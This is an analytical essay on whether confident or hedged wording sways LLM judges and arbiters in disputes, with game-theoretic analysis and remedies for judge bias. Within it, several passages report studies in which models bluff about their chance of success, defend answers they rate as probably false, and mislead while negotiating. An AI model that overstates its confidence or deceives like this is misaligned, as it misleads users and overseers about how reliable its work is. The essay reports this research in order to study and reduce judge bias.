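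Other studies locate where models represent certainty when they are not judging whether a claim is true. In *LLM Assertiveness can be Mechanistically Decomposed into Emotional and Logical Components*, Tsujimura and Tagade (2025) trained a small Llama model to predict how assertive people would find a text. The activations of highly assertive texts differed most from the rest in layers 5 and 6 of 16. These texts also formed two groups, which they called emotional and logical. If models that judge credibility make the same distinction, an outraged denial and a denial that cites figures might affect them differently. But only 25 of the 645 texts counted as highly assertive, and the group names came from ChatGPT's summaries of the groups.

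*Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) reports that a single direction in a model's internal representations controls how much uncertainty it expresses in its own answers. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, had two small models answer questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99. When a model was confidently wrong, the researchers replaced its answer with the right one, left the rest of the text unchanged, and traced which parts of the model responded. Removing less than 0.6 per cent of the connections between the model's parts eliminated 74 to 79 per cent of the signal for high confidence.

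These models were rating an answer, which is close to judging credibility, but the answer was supposedly their own, and the researchers changed its content, not its tone. The results therefore don't show whether the same parts of the models respond when somebody else writes "definitely" or "I think".

A model's stated confidence may be separate from its internal estimate of whether it is right. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes a finding by Miao and Ungar that models represent the two along orthogonal directions, so one can change without the other. If models acting as judges also represent a speaker's confidence separately from the truth of the claim, hedges needn't affect their assessment of the facts. The bias towards unhedged wording could enter later, when the judge turns these representations into a verdict.

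Separate directions for different kinds of uncertainty could help researchers tell whether a judge is misreading a hedged sentence or distrusting it. *U-Space* (2026) identifies directions for ambiguity, incompleteness, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. The incompleteness direction makes a model more likely to produce words such as "cannot" and "unable", while the general uncertainty direction favours "dubious" and "questionable". Researchers could give a judge the contractor's sentence, "I believe we agreed on 3 May, though I am not certain", and measure which direction the sentence activates. If removing the incompleteness direction changed the verdict, the judge had probably treated the sentence as failing to give a proper answer. If only removing the general uncertainty direction changed the verdict, the judge had more likely recognised the contractor's claim but treated it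 as doubtful.

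## Does it pay a party in a dispute to leave out its doubts?

Leaving out doubts probably helps a party when the arbiter cannot check the claim and nobody is likely to find out later who was right. Admitting doubt hurts a party most when the rest of the evidence is close to even. Nobody seems to have measured the effect with a model deciding between two opposing parties, so this answer is based on arithmetic, economic theory and experiments with related tasks.

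### What the hedge costs

Suppose the arbiter has only the two statements about the telephone call, and weighs hedges by how well they predicted wrong answers in the quiz data that Sadi and colleagues collected. If only one party hedges, that party then has a 28 per cent chance of being right. The table shows the contractor's percentage chance of being right for each combination of wording.

| | Client hedges | Client does not hedge |
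|---|---|---|
| Contractor hedges | 50 | 28 |
| Contractor does not hedge | 72 | 50 |

Leaving out the hedge raises the contractor's chance of winning by 22 points, whether or not the client hedges. The client can make the same calculation, and neither needs to know who is right to make it.

The contractor can get this advantage without lying about the call. Someone who is 70 per cent sure of the agreement and writes "We agreed on 3 May" believes the sentence but leaves out the doubt. Writing "We definitely agreed" would probably not help further, since the judges in EMBER accepted plain assertions more readily than strengthened ones.

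Most arbiters have to name a winner, so the hedge changes the verdict only in close cases. If the other evidence favours the contractor by two to one, a single honest hedge makes the contractor lose a case it would otherwise have won. If the other evidence favours the contractor by more than about 2.6 to one, the contractor wins even with the hedge.

A party can limit the damage more honestly by hedging only the part it doubts. A contractor who writes "We agreed to the change by telephone. I think the call was on 3 May" tells the arbiter that only the date is uncertain. This doesn't help a contractor who is unsure about the agreement itself.

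### When every party does the same

If both parties leave out their doubts, each has an even chance, just as if both had admitted them. Neither has gained anything, but the arbiter has lost some information. When speakers hedge as they did in the quiz, an arbiter can side with the unhedged party whenever only one hedges and toss a coin otherwise. That arbiter is right in about 57 per cent of disputes:

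0.220 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.220 − 0.084) = 0.568

When nobody hedges, the figure is 50 per cent. The loss is modest because hedges were weak evidence to begin with.

A party who goes on hedging after the others have stopped fares worse. If nine parties in ten never hedge, whether they are right or wrong, and the tenth hedges at the rates in the quiz, then right parties as a group hedge 1.11 per cent of the time and wrong ones 2.47 per cent. Hedges still come more often from parties who are wrong, so a party who hedges alone has a 31 per cent chance of being right. An arbiter who reasons perfectly would find against that party, but would give an even chance to an equally doubtful party who left out its doubts.

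The calculation changes if the parties who are wrong tend to know it. Suppose right parties still hedge 11.1 per cent of the time, but 55 per cent of wrong parties are lying and never hedge. If the other wrong parties still hedge 24.7 per cent of the time, wrong parties as a group hedge 0.45 × 24.7 = 11.1 per cent of the time, so a hedge is no longer evidence either way. If more than 55 per cent were lying, a hedge would count in its author's favour, and liars would then have a reason to hedge too.

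### Cheap talk

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that the sender loses nothing by sending and the receiver cannot verify. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model, in which a sender who knows something the receiver does not sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Crawford and Sobel found that in equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its own behaviour alone, the sender reveals only roughly where the truth lies. Under certain assumptions, the messages can be more informative the more alike the two sides' preferences are.

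An example shows why the messages become vague. Before the dispute reaches the arbiter, the contractor asks the site manager, who was also on the call, how likely it is that the client agreed. The contractor wants to spend a share of the budget on the claim equal to that probability, so 60 per cent if the probability is 0.6. The site manager always wants to spend 10 percentage points more. If the contractor believed every figure, the manager would add 10 points to each one, and the contractor would learn to subtract them.

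If every probability is equally likely initially, the manager can credibly send at most two different messages, "unlikely" for probabilities below 0.3 and "likely" for those above. The contractor spends 15 per cent of the budget after the first and 65 per cent after the second, the midpoints of the two ranges. A manager whose probability is exactly 0.3 would like to spend 40 per cent, which is 25 points from either amount, and so has no preference between the messages. Above 0.3 the manager prefers "likely", and below it "unlikely". If the manager wanted to spend 25 points too much instead of 10, the cut-off would fall to zero and the contractor would learn nothing.

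Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the two extremes of how closely the sender's and receiver's interests align. When both want the same thing, an equilibrium exists in which the sender reveals everything. When one side's gain is always the other's loss, the receiver does no better than with "babbling", the economists' term for meaningless messages.

Arbitration differs slightly from the second case. The contractor and the client are opponents, but each addresses the arbiter, who wants only to reach the right decision. The contractor, however, wants to win whether or not the parties agreed. If wording that any party could choose improved the odds of winning, every party would choose it, and it would stop being evidence.

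The theory also assumes that the arbiter notices this and then ignores tone. But a language model's judgments are shaped by its training, so it may keep rating unhedged accounts as more credible even after hedges have stopped being informative. In that case, the reward for leaving out doubt would never disappear.

### When honest doubt can survive

Confidence is a useful signal between people who want the same outcome. Thomas and McFadyen worked this out in 1995, several years before Price and Stone used the term "confidence heuristic" for much the same idea. In *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (2018), Pulford, Colman and colleagues explain the theory using the example of two friends choosing between two restaurants. Ava has heard from her sister that the Thai one is much better, and Ben knows nothing about either. Ava speaks with more confidence, so Ben defers to her, and both eat well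 even if she never gives her reason.

The theory assumes that people express confidence in proportion to how sure they are, and that listeners find confident statements more persuasive. Thomas and McFadyen showed mathematically that when both assumptions hold and two people have the same interests, they reliably reach the best joint decision. As Pulford and colleagues point out, the result doesn't extend to a used-car dealer who promises that a car is good for five more years.

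Pulford and colleagues tested the theory on pairs of students who had to identify a suspect from nine photographs. Each student had a computer-made likeness that the other could not see. One likeness closely resembled the suspect, while the other resembled nobody in particular. The students could talk, and their pay depended on both decisions. As predicted, those with the better likeness tended to be more confident and to persuade their partners. The effect was much larger in a second experiment, which used geometric shapes. In a third experiment, the effect was about as strong by instant message as face to face, so people seem able to tell from words alone who knows more.

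An arbiter can make some use of this by looking for statements from before the parties fell out. On 4 May, the site manager had every reason to give the contractor an accurate account of the call. A message from that day reading "I think they agreed, but I'd get it in writing" is better evidence of doubt than anything either side writes for the arbiter. (The party that holds such a message may choose not to submit it.)

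It also helps when claims can be checked. Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, contrasts cheap talk with verifiable disclosure, where people can withhold information but cannot lie about it, and describes the two as ends of a continuum. A site log is near the verifiable end. A signed statement about the call falls in between, since a lie may bring a penalty if it is discovered. Leaving out "I think" is close to pure cheap talk, because there is seldom a record of how sure the contractor felt.

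That makes penalties hard to design. Suppose the claim is worth $10,000 and each party's chance of winning equals the probability the arbiter assigns to that party being right. Leaving out the hedge adds 22 percentage points to the contractor's chance of winning, an expected gain of $2,200. The contractor is privately 60 per cent sure of the agreement, and there is a one in four chance that a recording of the call turns up after the award, so the chance that a recording proves the contractor wrong is 0.4 × 0.25, or 10 per cent. To cancel the gain, the fine for a confident statement that proves false would have to be $22,000, more than twice the value of the claim. A fine that large would also deter people who are sincerely sure of what they remember.

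A check that costs money may restrain nobody, since listeners in the experiments by Sah and colleagues rarely paid to check a confident adviser.

### What repeated dealings change

Someone who expects to meet the same listener again has a reputation to protect. This reduces the temptation to overstate confidence but doesn't remove it, according to *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026). In the paper's game, an AI agent offers to do a series of tasks for a user. The user can do each task herself, which takes effort but always works, or pay the agent a fee and risk the task failing. The agent earns the fee whether or not it succeeds.

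| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *r* | What a completed task is worth to the user |
| *e* | The cost to the user of doing the task herself |
| *c* | The agent's fee, which is lower than *e* |
| ρ | The agent's true chance of success, known only to the agent: high (ρ⁺) on easy tasks, low (ρ⁻) on hard ones |
| *s* | The chance of success that the agent reports, either high or low |
| θ | The agent's ability, meaning how often its tasks are easy ones |
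| *h* | The user's estimate of the chance that the agent is honest |
| μ | The user's estimate of the chance that the agent is able |
| δ | The weight that the agent puts on the current fee; 1 − δ is the weight on the later one |

The user should hire the agent when its chance of success is above a threshold:

threshold = 1 − (*e* − *c*) / *r*

If a completed task is worth $10 to the user, doing it herself costs $6 and the agent's fee is $2, the threshold is 1 − (6 − 2)/10, or 0.6. An honest agent always reports its true chance of completing the task, while a strategic one reports whatever chance will earn it the most in fees. The user learns whether the agent can do a task only if she hires it.

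Arghal and colleagues proved that a two-round game has no equilibrium in which strategic agents report honestly in either round, considering only equilibria whose final round the two sides could not both improve on. If every agent were honest, the user would blame any failure on bad luck. Strategic agents would then start to bluff, because bluffing would carry no penalty.

How much they bluff in the first round depends on how far the user trusts them. The results here are for a user who hires the agent only when it reports a high chance. If the agent's reputation is good enough to survive a failure, a strategic agent bluffs on every hard task. If one failure would ruin its reputation but a success would preserve it, the agent compares the fee it can earn now with the later fee it may lose. It bluffs every time when

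δ > (1 − ρ⁻) × (1 − δ)

When hard tasks succeed 15 per cent of the time, that happens once the current fee carries more than about 46 per cent of the weight. An agent that cares more about the future still bluffs on some hard tasks. So a good reputation can make it safer to exaggerate, even though it might seem a reason to trust someone's confidence.

In the final round, an agent has no later fee to protect, so every strategic agent makes a high report if that is enough to win the task. A party who will appear before an arbiter only once is in much the same position. The contractor may even have less to fear than the agent, because the user sees whether each delegated task succeeds, while the truth about the call may never come out.

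Arghal and colleagues then had a language model play the agent. They told it its true chance of success on each task, so it could not exaggerate by mistake. Across 100 combinations of trust and patience, the model claimed high confidence on 98.3 per cent of the easy tasks and 56.0 per cent of the hard ones. It bluffed less than the theory predicts. Where the only equilibrium was to bluff every time, it did so 71.6 per cent of the time, probably because it underestimated how likely the user was to accept a high report. On average, it put her chance of accepting at about 68 per cent when she was certain to accept.

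If half of all tasks were easy, 64 per cent of this model's high reports would come from easy tasks, compared with all of an honest agent's. The model's low reports would still be very reliable, since about 96 per cent would come from hard tasks. Admissions of doubt therefore stay credible in this game even when claims of confidence do not, so admitting doubt still puts a party at a disadvantage.

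The model also exaggerated its confidence on real maths questions, where it had to estimate its own chance of being right. Its average confidence was about 10 points above its accuracy outside the game, and the game's incentives widened that gap to 19 points. Its confidence also became less informative, averaging 28.5 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones outside the game but only 13.9 points higher inside it.

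Arghal and colleagues calculated that a user who trusted the model's reports would lose 68 per cent of what she could have gained from an honest agent. Even if she knew exactly how the model exaggerated, she could recover less than a third of that loss, because the rest was due to information missing from the reports. An arbiter who learns to distrust flat assertions has the same problem, because she still cannot tell which of two confident-sounding parties is unsure.

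### When a model writes the statement

A party may leave out its doubts without meaning to, since someone who asks a chatbot to tidy up a statement could get back a more confident one. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to paraphrase or rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to make a sentence more certain as to make it less certain. In one example, a report gave lung disease as one possible explanation for a finding, and the paraphrase stated it as the cause.

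Repeated rewriting can add to the effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20 per cent of the medical sentences after one paraphrase and 40 per cent after five. Instructions to preserve certainty reduced the problem but did not remove it. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, scored the certainty, though it agreed with the average human rating better than a typical individual rater did. The models made these changes even though nobody in the study had a case to win. A witness statement that goes through several drafts could lose "I believe" in the same way. A model that summarises the parties' statements could also help a hedging party if it dropped the hedge before the arbiter read the summary.

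Models that are trying to persuade also hedge less than people do. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave 1,242 people an online quiz. Some chatted with a partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for succeeding, who argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Quiz takers followed Claude's suggestion 67.5 per cent of the time, compared with 59.9 per cent for human persuaders. For wrong answers, the figures were 45.7 and 35.4 per cent.

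Claude used fewer hedges than the human persuaders, but this doesn't seem to be why it was more persuasive. The number of hedges in a persuader's messages did not predict whether quiz takers went along with them. Extreme words, such as "completely" and "totally", did predict it, and Claude used more of those. That link may not be causal, because Claude also wrote about five times as many words per chat, and the researchers counted words without considering how the persuaders used them. The hedging result is still a reason not to assume that every hedge makes its author less persuasive, at least with human listeners who know part of the answer.

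Quiz takers became more wary of Claude after noticing that it was wrong. Their agreement with Claude fell from 72.6 to 60.5 per cent after an exchange in which it argued for a wrong answer and they stayed at least 80 per cent confident in the right one. The same experience with a human persuader made no clear difference.

A model can also stand firmly behind a claim that it rates as probably false. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) asked three open-weight models for two ratings of each answer they gave. "Belief" was how likely the answer was to be correct, and "commitment" was how firmly the model could defend it if someone challenged it. The researchers subtracted one from the other:

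gap = commitment − belief

When Qwen3 32B was told to give a false answer and make it seem honest, its deceptive answers on one set of ethical dilemmas had an average commitment of 0.438 and an average belief of 0.073, a gap of about 0.36. When it was also told to express maximum certainty, commitment rose to 0.850 and belief fell to 0.054, widening the gap to about 0.80. The added instruction raised commitment for all three models on all three sets of questions and changed belief by no more than 0.035.

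These numbers are the models' own reports and don't measure how confident the wording was. The instruction to express maximum certainty also told the model to report the highest confidence it could justify, so part of the increase comes from following that instruction. But milder instructions had a similar, smaller effect. Asking for a false answer that seemed honest, rather than one stated plainly, raised commitment in eight of nine comparisons and barely changed belief.

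Asad and colleagues showed people pairs of deceptive answers to the same question, without the ratings, and asked which they would be more likely to follow. People chose the answer with higher commitment in 78 per cent of pairs, though the answers may also have differed in other ways, such as the quality of the reasoning. A drafting model can write a firm defence for a party with a weak case without rating the claim as likely.

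Models may mislead with little prompting when they represent one side. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), pairs of models haggled over everyday goods such as rice and soap. In some trials, only one side knew the other's price limit. Another model then rated how honest the better-informed side had been about its own limit, from 0 for outright lies to 4 for complete openness. The averages for five models ranged from about 1.0 to 1.3, close to the score for "misleading but technically true". In one exchange, a seller whose lowest acceptable price was $1.29 offered $1.95 as a "fair price".

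Dishonesty did not help these models, and the less informed side usually got the better deal. But when the researchers trained a small model to maximise its profit, it bargained better and became less honest. A firm that trained a drafting model on which statements win disputes might get a similar result, and the model could learn to drop hedges without being told to.

### How close the evidence comes to real disputes

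Studies of models in legal settings have varied factors other than expressed doubt. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) introduced JuryBench, a set of 500 invented criminal cases, and had 20 models play jurors with different political views. The jurors decided each case with and without an emotional statement from the defendant. Depending on the model, the verdict stayed the same 68 to 86 per cent of the time. The statement made 15 of the 20 models harsher on average, but the largest change was only about 0.6 points on a 15-point scale of severity.

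Wu's results do not show that model jurors barely notice how a party speaks. Wu compared an emotional statement with no statement, so the jurors who received a statement also had more content to consider. Only the defendant made a statement, and the cases have no known right answer. Expressing emotion is also different from expressing doubt, since a defendant who says "I was terrified" may be entirely certain about what happened.

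*Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulated more than 14,000 mediations based on 330 real civil disputes in China. The study varied how "assertive" the parties were, but it used the word for how hard a party pursues its own interests, not how sure it sounds. A party could hedge in every sentence, refuse every compromise and still count as highly assertive. A mediator also looks for a settlement that both sides will accept, which doesn't require deciding whose account is correct.

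*DRAssist* (2025) tested models on a task closer to an arbiter's. The models read real disputes about car insurance and internet domain names and named the stronger party. The researchers then compared these answers with the actual outcomes. The models did best when they assessed each argument separately before choosing a side. The study did not vary how certain the parties sounded.

No published experiment appears to have asked a model to judge between two opposing accounts that differ only in hedging. The closest results come from the answer pairs in EMBER and in Datta and Baitalik. In those tests, the judge either had a reference answer or could often work out the right one, and the answers did not come from parties with something to gain.

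### The experiment that is missing

The best test would use invented disputes, in which only the researchers know the truth. Both accounts should give the same amount of detail, including a date. Each party's account would have three versions, plain, hedged and strengthened, making nine combinations per dispute. The researchers would show each combination with the accounts in both orders and run every prompt twice. With 200 disputes, this would produce 200 × 9 × 2 × 2 = 7,200 verdicts for each model.

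The arbiter should give a probability as well as a winner, because a verdict alone does not show how strong a preference is. A slight preference should disappear once there is a relevant document. The researchers could test this by adding records of different strengths, such as an order for materials on 4 May, and finding how strong a record must be before the hedge stops affecting the verdict.

A test can show whether a preference is a mistake only if the arbiter knows how informative the hedges are. One group of prompts could state that the researchers added hedges at random, so the only party to hedge should still have a 50 per cent chance of being right. Another could give the hedging rates from the quiz, which would justify an answer of 28 per cent. A third could give no information, as in a real dispute. An arbiter that answered 28 per cent in all three groups would be applying a fixed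 habit. One that answered 10 per cent in the second would be overreacting even to informative hedges.

Some versions should express doubt only about the date. If "We agreed by telephone, I think on 3 May" did as badly as "I think we agreed by telephone on 3 May", the model would be reacting to the hedge itself rather than to what it means.

Fixed statements can show how an arbiter treats hedges but not how parties respond. Measuring their response would require people or models to write their own statements after seeing strong or weak evidence about an invented call. One group would earn money for winning and the other for the arbiter's accuracy. Cheap-talk theory predicts that over many rounds the first group will drop its hedges and the second will keep them, so the arbiter will be more accurate with the second. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), a benchmark of models whose interests differ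 from those of the people they advise, includes 39,569 published messages that could help in planning such a study. The comparison should include an arbiter that ignores tone, because a rule that doesn't penalize hedging would give both groups the same reason to be honest.

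## What makes a model judge less swayed by wording?

A model judge is less swayed by wording when the prompt explains exactly how wording can mislead, or when the judge has to collect evidence before scoring. Vague warnings and ordinary requests to reason step by step are less reliable, and some have made the problem worse. Developers can also retrain a judge or edit its internal representations, which has large effects but can overcorrect.

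All of these remedies are meant to make the judge ignore tone. The alternative is to make tone more informative by giving speakers a reason to express only as much confidence as they have. That usually requires a way to find out later who was right.

### Warnings and second looks

Yin and colleagues tested two remedies on their pairs of confident falsehoods and less certain truths. The first was a warning in the judge's prompt about the tendency to favour emphatic answers, with instructions to consider only the facts and not to penalise phrases such as "I think". The second was a self-critique, in which the judge chose an answer, reviewed its verdict for signs that confident wording had influenced it, then read that review and chose again.

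The table shows the percentage of times each judge chose the true answer. The outside critic, a smaller model trained to detect four other biases, wrote the review in place of the judge.

| Judge | Standard prompt | Warning | Self-critique | Outside critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.4 | 99.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 91.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92.8 | 96.4 | 96.2 | 91.6 |

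Both remedies roughly halved the errors of the two weaker judges. The judges also chose again after reading the outside critic's review and did no better, so a second chance to choose doesn't explain the gain from self-critique. Because the true answer was always the less certain one, some of the gain may come from judges simply distrusting confidence. The warning may encourage this, since judges are told that confidence can hide falsehoods but not that confident answers are often right.

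The warning worked better than self-critique against invented citations, raising Claude Opus 4.6's score from 78.8 to 90.6 per cent, compared with 84.4 for self-critique. Of the judge's 106 original errors, the warning corrected 62 and self-critique 28. In its review of the example about vaccines and autism, Claude recognised that the cited paper was fraudulent but still found no bias, because the judge might have chosen that answer for its relevance to the question. The review prompt called for clear, specific evidence of bias, and a model rarely has such evidence about why it chose an answer.

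A much shorter warning helped less. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty* followed its main EMBER tests with two separate trials on Llama 3 70B. One told the model that the epistemic markers "may be deceiving", and the other asked it to reason step by step. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts, using GPT-4's correct answers for the single-answer task.

| Task | Wording | Standard prompt | Short warning | Step-by-step reasoning |
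|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer, with a reference answer | Plain | 94.8 | 93.6 | 93.6 |
| Single answer, with a reference answer | Hedged | 91.8 | 89.3 | 80.0 |
| Pair, no reference answer | Both plain | 88.5 | 88.3 | 94.8 |
| Pair, no reference answer | Only the correct one hedged | 72.0 | 74.1 | 87.1 |

EMBER concludes that both prompts made the judge more robust. For hedges, this is true of the pairs and of GPT-4's wrong answers judged singly. With either prompt, the share of verdicts that changed on those wrong answers fell from 13.5 to 9.6 per cent. But on correct answers judged singly, the loss from hedging grew from 3.0 points to 4.3 with the warning and 13.6 with step-by-step reasoning. The short warning didn't tell the judge what to do about the markers, so the judge could have followed it by trusting hedged answers even less.

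### When reasoning helps and when it hurts

Reasoning probably helped with the pairs because it let the judge work out the answers. Its accuracy rose even when neither answer had a marker. When the judge has a reference answer, it has little to work out, and reasoning may only give it more opportunity to focus on a phrase such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer". Reading the judge's reasoning on the answers it newly rejected would show whether this happened.

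The form of the reasoning also matters. Tapwal and colleagues had five small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, compare summaries of the same document, and made one summary more assertive without changing its facts. They tried three prompts:

- **Direct verdict:** the judge chose a summary and briefly explained why.
- **Criteria:** the judge had to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before choosing.
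- **Evidence first:** the judge wrote notes on the same four criteria, quoting passages to support them. It then scored the summaries using only those notes, which it could no longer change.

The assertive rewrite raised a summary's chance of winning by 4 to 11 percentage points with the direct-verdict prompt, 8 to 14 with the criteria prompt, and at most 2 with the evidence-first prompt. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that an assertive tone earns undeserved credit under criteria such as fluency. That can't fully explain the criteria prompt's larger effect, because the evidence-first prompt used the same criteria. Another possible reason is that the judge wrote little or no reasoning before choosing, since the published criteria prompt asks for the verdict before the explanation.

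The evidence-first prompt might help an arbiter less than it helped these judges. When the summaries were nearly equivalent and there was no hint of which was better, judges using that prompt declared a tie in 82 to 94 per cent of cases, while judges giving a direct verdict almost never did. An arbiter has to name a winner, so tone could still influence its choice.

These results don't necessarily conflict with JudgeBiasBench, in which reasoning models were generally less biased. Zhou and colleagues single out Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, which can reason at length before answering. Developers train such models to reach correct answers by reasoning, whereas a list of criteria only changes the instructions given to a small model without that training. The stronger models also know more. Kimi K2, which is not on the list of reasoning models, reversed a slightly smaller share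 of its correct verdicts in the assertiveness test than o4-mini or DeepSeek-R1. General ability may therefore matter as much as reasoning.

Bhalla and Gligorić tested a form of reasoning aimed directly at the speaker's influence. Before answering a debate question, the model went through five steps:

1. Identify what the user's statement suggests.
2. Consider what the answer would be if the user had suggested the opposite.
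3. Reason from general knowledge.
4. Give the answer it would choose if it ignored the user's view.
5. Weigh both possibilities and give a final answer.

This moved most of the models' sycophancy scores close to zero. When the user said "probably", Llama 4 Scout's score fell from 0.97 to 0.07. The model had been about nine times as likely to say "yes" when pushed towards that answer as when pushed away from it, and this fell to about 1.2 times. Gemma 3 4B still scored 0.37 when the user sounded certain. Claude Haiku 4.5, which already tended to resist insistent users, moved further against them, to −0.37.

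A plain instruction not to be sycophantic was much less reliable than the five-step prompt. It made Llama more sycophantic and had the least effect when users sounded most certain. But the five-step prompt also included ten worked examples, and models given the plain instruction had to answer in a single word. A fairer test would compare the five-step prompt with one that has ten examples of ordinary reasoning, without the step about the opposite suggestion.

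Ignoring a speaker's tone is useful only if the model still responds to evidence. Bhalla and Gligorić found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 still took account of facts for or against a claim while using the five steps. An arbiter would likewise need to be able to change its view of the telephone call because of an order for materials on 4 May, but not because of the word "definitely".

### Changing the judge itself

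Developers can train a judge on examples in which the worse answer has the more appealing style. Zhou and colleagues took pairs of answers with one marked as better and had GPT-4o write additional wrong answers, each with a subtle error and a misleading feature, such as an assertive tone. They showed Qwen2.5 7B some of GPT-4o's reasoning about such cases, then rewarded it for reaching the right verdicts. The table's percentages combine all twelve biases in JudgeBiasBench, so the effect on assertiveness bias alone may differ.

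| Training | Right on the original pairs | Right on the rewritten pairs | Bias sensitivity rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8 | 61.4 | 26.9 |
| Same method, ordinary answers only | 73.1 | 64.9 | 20.7 |
| With the misleading wrong answers | 72.1 | 77.4 | 10.8 |

The training more than halved the rate at which bias turned right verdicts into wrong ones, but it may also have created a bias in the opposite direction. A judge that ignored the misleading features should do about equally well on both sets of pairs, but the trained judge did 5.3 points better when the worse answer had the misleading feature. Per 100 pairs, about 8 verdicts went from right to wrong and 13 from wrong to right.

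The training data could explain this. GPT-4o added the misleading features only to wrong answers, so the judge could learn to treat an assertive tone as a sign of error. (JudgeBiasBench also leaves out many rewritten pairs that a strong judge got wrong, which may account for some of the difference.) An arbiter trained this way might mark down a client who is certain and right. Adding an assertive tone to equal numbers of right and wrong answers should prevent this.

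Fein and colleagues reduced reward models' penalty for hedging without retraining them, by subtracting the direction for hedging from the activations:

new activations = *h* − α(*p* · *h*)*p*

Here *h* is the list of activations, *p* is the direction scaled to length 1, and α is the strength of the correction. Suppose the activations are (3, 1) for a hedged answer and (1, 1) for the plain version, so that *p* is (1, 0). With α = 1, both sets of activations become (0, 1) and the answers receive the same score. With α = 0.5, the activations become (1.5, 1) and (0.5, 1), which halves the difference between them.

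Real activations are less tidy, so the correction reduced the penalty without making the scores identical. After the correction, all five reward models tended to prefer the plain version of an answer on questions they had ranked correctly and the hedged version on questions they had ranked wrongly. This is close to ideal, because a hedge is more appropriate when the answer may be wrong. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a broad test of reward models, stayed at 70.1 per cent.

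The same method can also remove useful information. Fein and colleagues applied it in their test with confidence labels. For the Skywork model built on Qwen 8B, a full-strength correction raised the correlation between the label it preferred and whether it was right from 0.18 to 0.39, but a correction 1.5 times as strong lowered it to 0.01. For the Skywork model built on Llama, even the full-strength correction lowered the correlation, from 0.35 to 0.13. Developers would therefore need to choose the strength separately for each model.

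### Neutral wording

Someone who cannot change the judge could have another model rewrite both accounts as plain assertions before the judge reads them, such as "We agreed to the change by telephone on 3 May" and "No change was agreed". The rewriting model should delete "I believe" but keep "more or less", because it affects what the contractor is claiming, and "according to my notes", because it names a source. The parties should check the result, because models often alter a claim when they paraphrase it.

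The EMBER pairs include the same answers with and without hedges, so they give an idea of how much perfect rewriting could help. Removing the hedge would raise Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 46.8 to 77.0 per cent when only the correct answer had one, but lower it from 94.1 to 77.0 per cent when only the wrong answer did.

The overall effect depends on who hedges. If right and wrong speakers hedged as often as the models that Sadi and colleagues studied, Llama 3 8B's accuracy with the hedges left in would be:

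0.084 × 46.8 + 0.220 × 94.1 + 0.027 × 78.9 + 0.669 × 77.0 = 78.3

The four terms cover pairs in which only the correct answer has a hedge, only the wrong one does, both do, and neither does. Without hedges, this judge's accuracy is 77.0 per cent, so neutral rewriting would make it slightly less accurate overall. GPT-4o's accuracy would fall from 93.5 to 93.3 per cent. Rewriting would greatly help honest speakers who are right but unsure, but it would sometimes also help speakers who are unsure because they are wrong.

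Losing the hedges reduces accuracy more when the arbiter has no other evidence. In the telephone dispute, it would lower the best possible accuracy from about 57 to 50 per cent.

A better design might keep each party's doubts but present them separately from the claims. The arbiter could first assess the neutral accounts and the records, and write down a probability. It could then read a short note on what each party was unsure about and why, and adjust the probability by a limited amount. A doubt about only the date would then be less likely to count against the whole claim.

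### Swapping the markers

Swapping the hedged and confident wording between the parties shows whether tone decided a case. The arbiter judges the original statements, then judges a version in which the contractor writes "We agreed on 3 May" and the client writes "I believe no change was agreed, though I am not certain." If the contractor loses the first time and wins the second, the wording determined the verdict. The arbiter should judge each version several times in fresh sessions, because its verdict can vary by chance.

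The EMBER results include such a swap. The table shows how often each judge picked the correct answer when that answer had a strengthener and the wrong one had a hedge, and how often when the markers were swapped.

| Judge | Correct answer strengthened, wrong one hedged (%) | After the swap (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 89.4 | 52.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 93.5 | 75.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 88.4 | 63.4 |
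| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.1 | 88.8 |
| GPT-4o | 94.8 | 90.3 |

The swap must have changed at least 37 per cent of Llama 3 8B's verdicts and at least 4.5 per cent of GPT-4o's. The true shares could be higher, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

If the arbiter gives probabilities, combining the two versions can also remove the effect of tone. Suppose the records favour the contractor by two to one, and being the only party to hedge multiplies a party's odds by 0.38. The contractor's odds are 2 × 0.38 = 0.76 in the original and 2 / 0.38 = 5.26 after the swap. The square root of their product is 2, the odds from the records alone. This result is exact only if tone has the same effect on the odds in both versions. Like neutral rewriting, this method also discards any information in the original hedge.

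Some hedges can't be moved from one party to the other without changing the evidence as well as the tone. An example is a contractor writing "I am not certain, because the line kept cutting out". If the verdict changes when those words are given to the client, there may be a good reason for the change, and a human arbiter should review it.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Hedges would be more useful if speakers had a reason to match them to their real doubts. A proper scoring rule gives them that reason through a penalty that depends on their stated probability and whether the claim turns out to be true. Speakers expect the lowest penalty when they report the probability they believe. Under the Brier score, for example, the penalty for a single claim is (*r* − *y*)², where *r* is the reported probability and *y* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false.

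Suppose the contractor is privately 70 per cent sure that the client agreed. The table shows what the contractor should expect from four possible reports.

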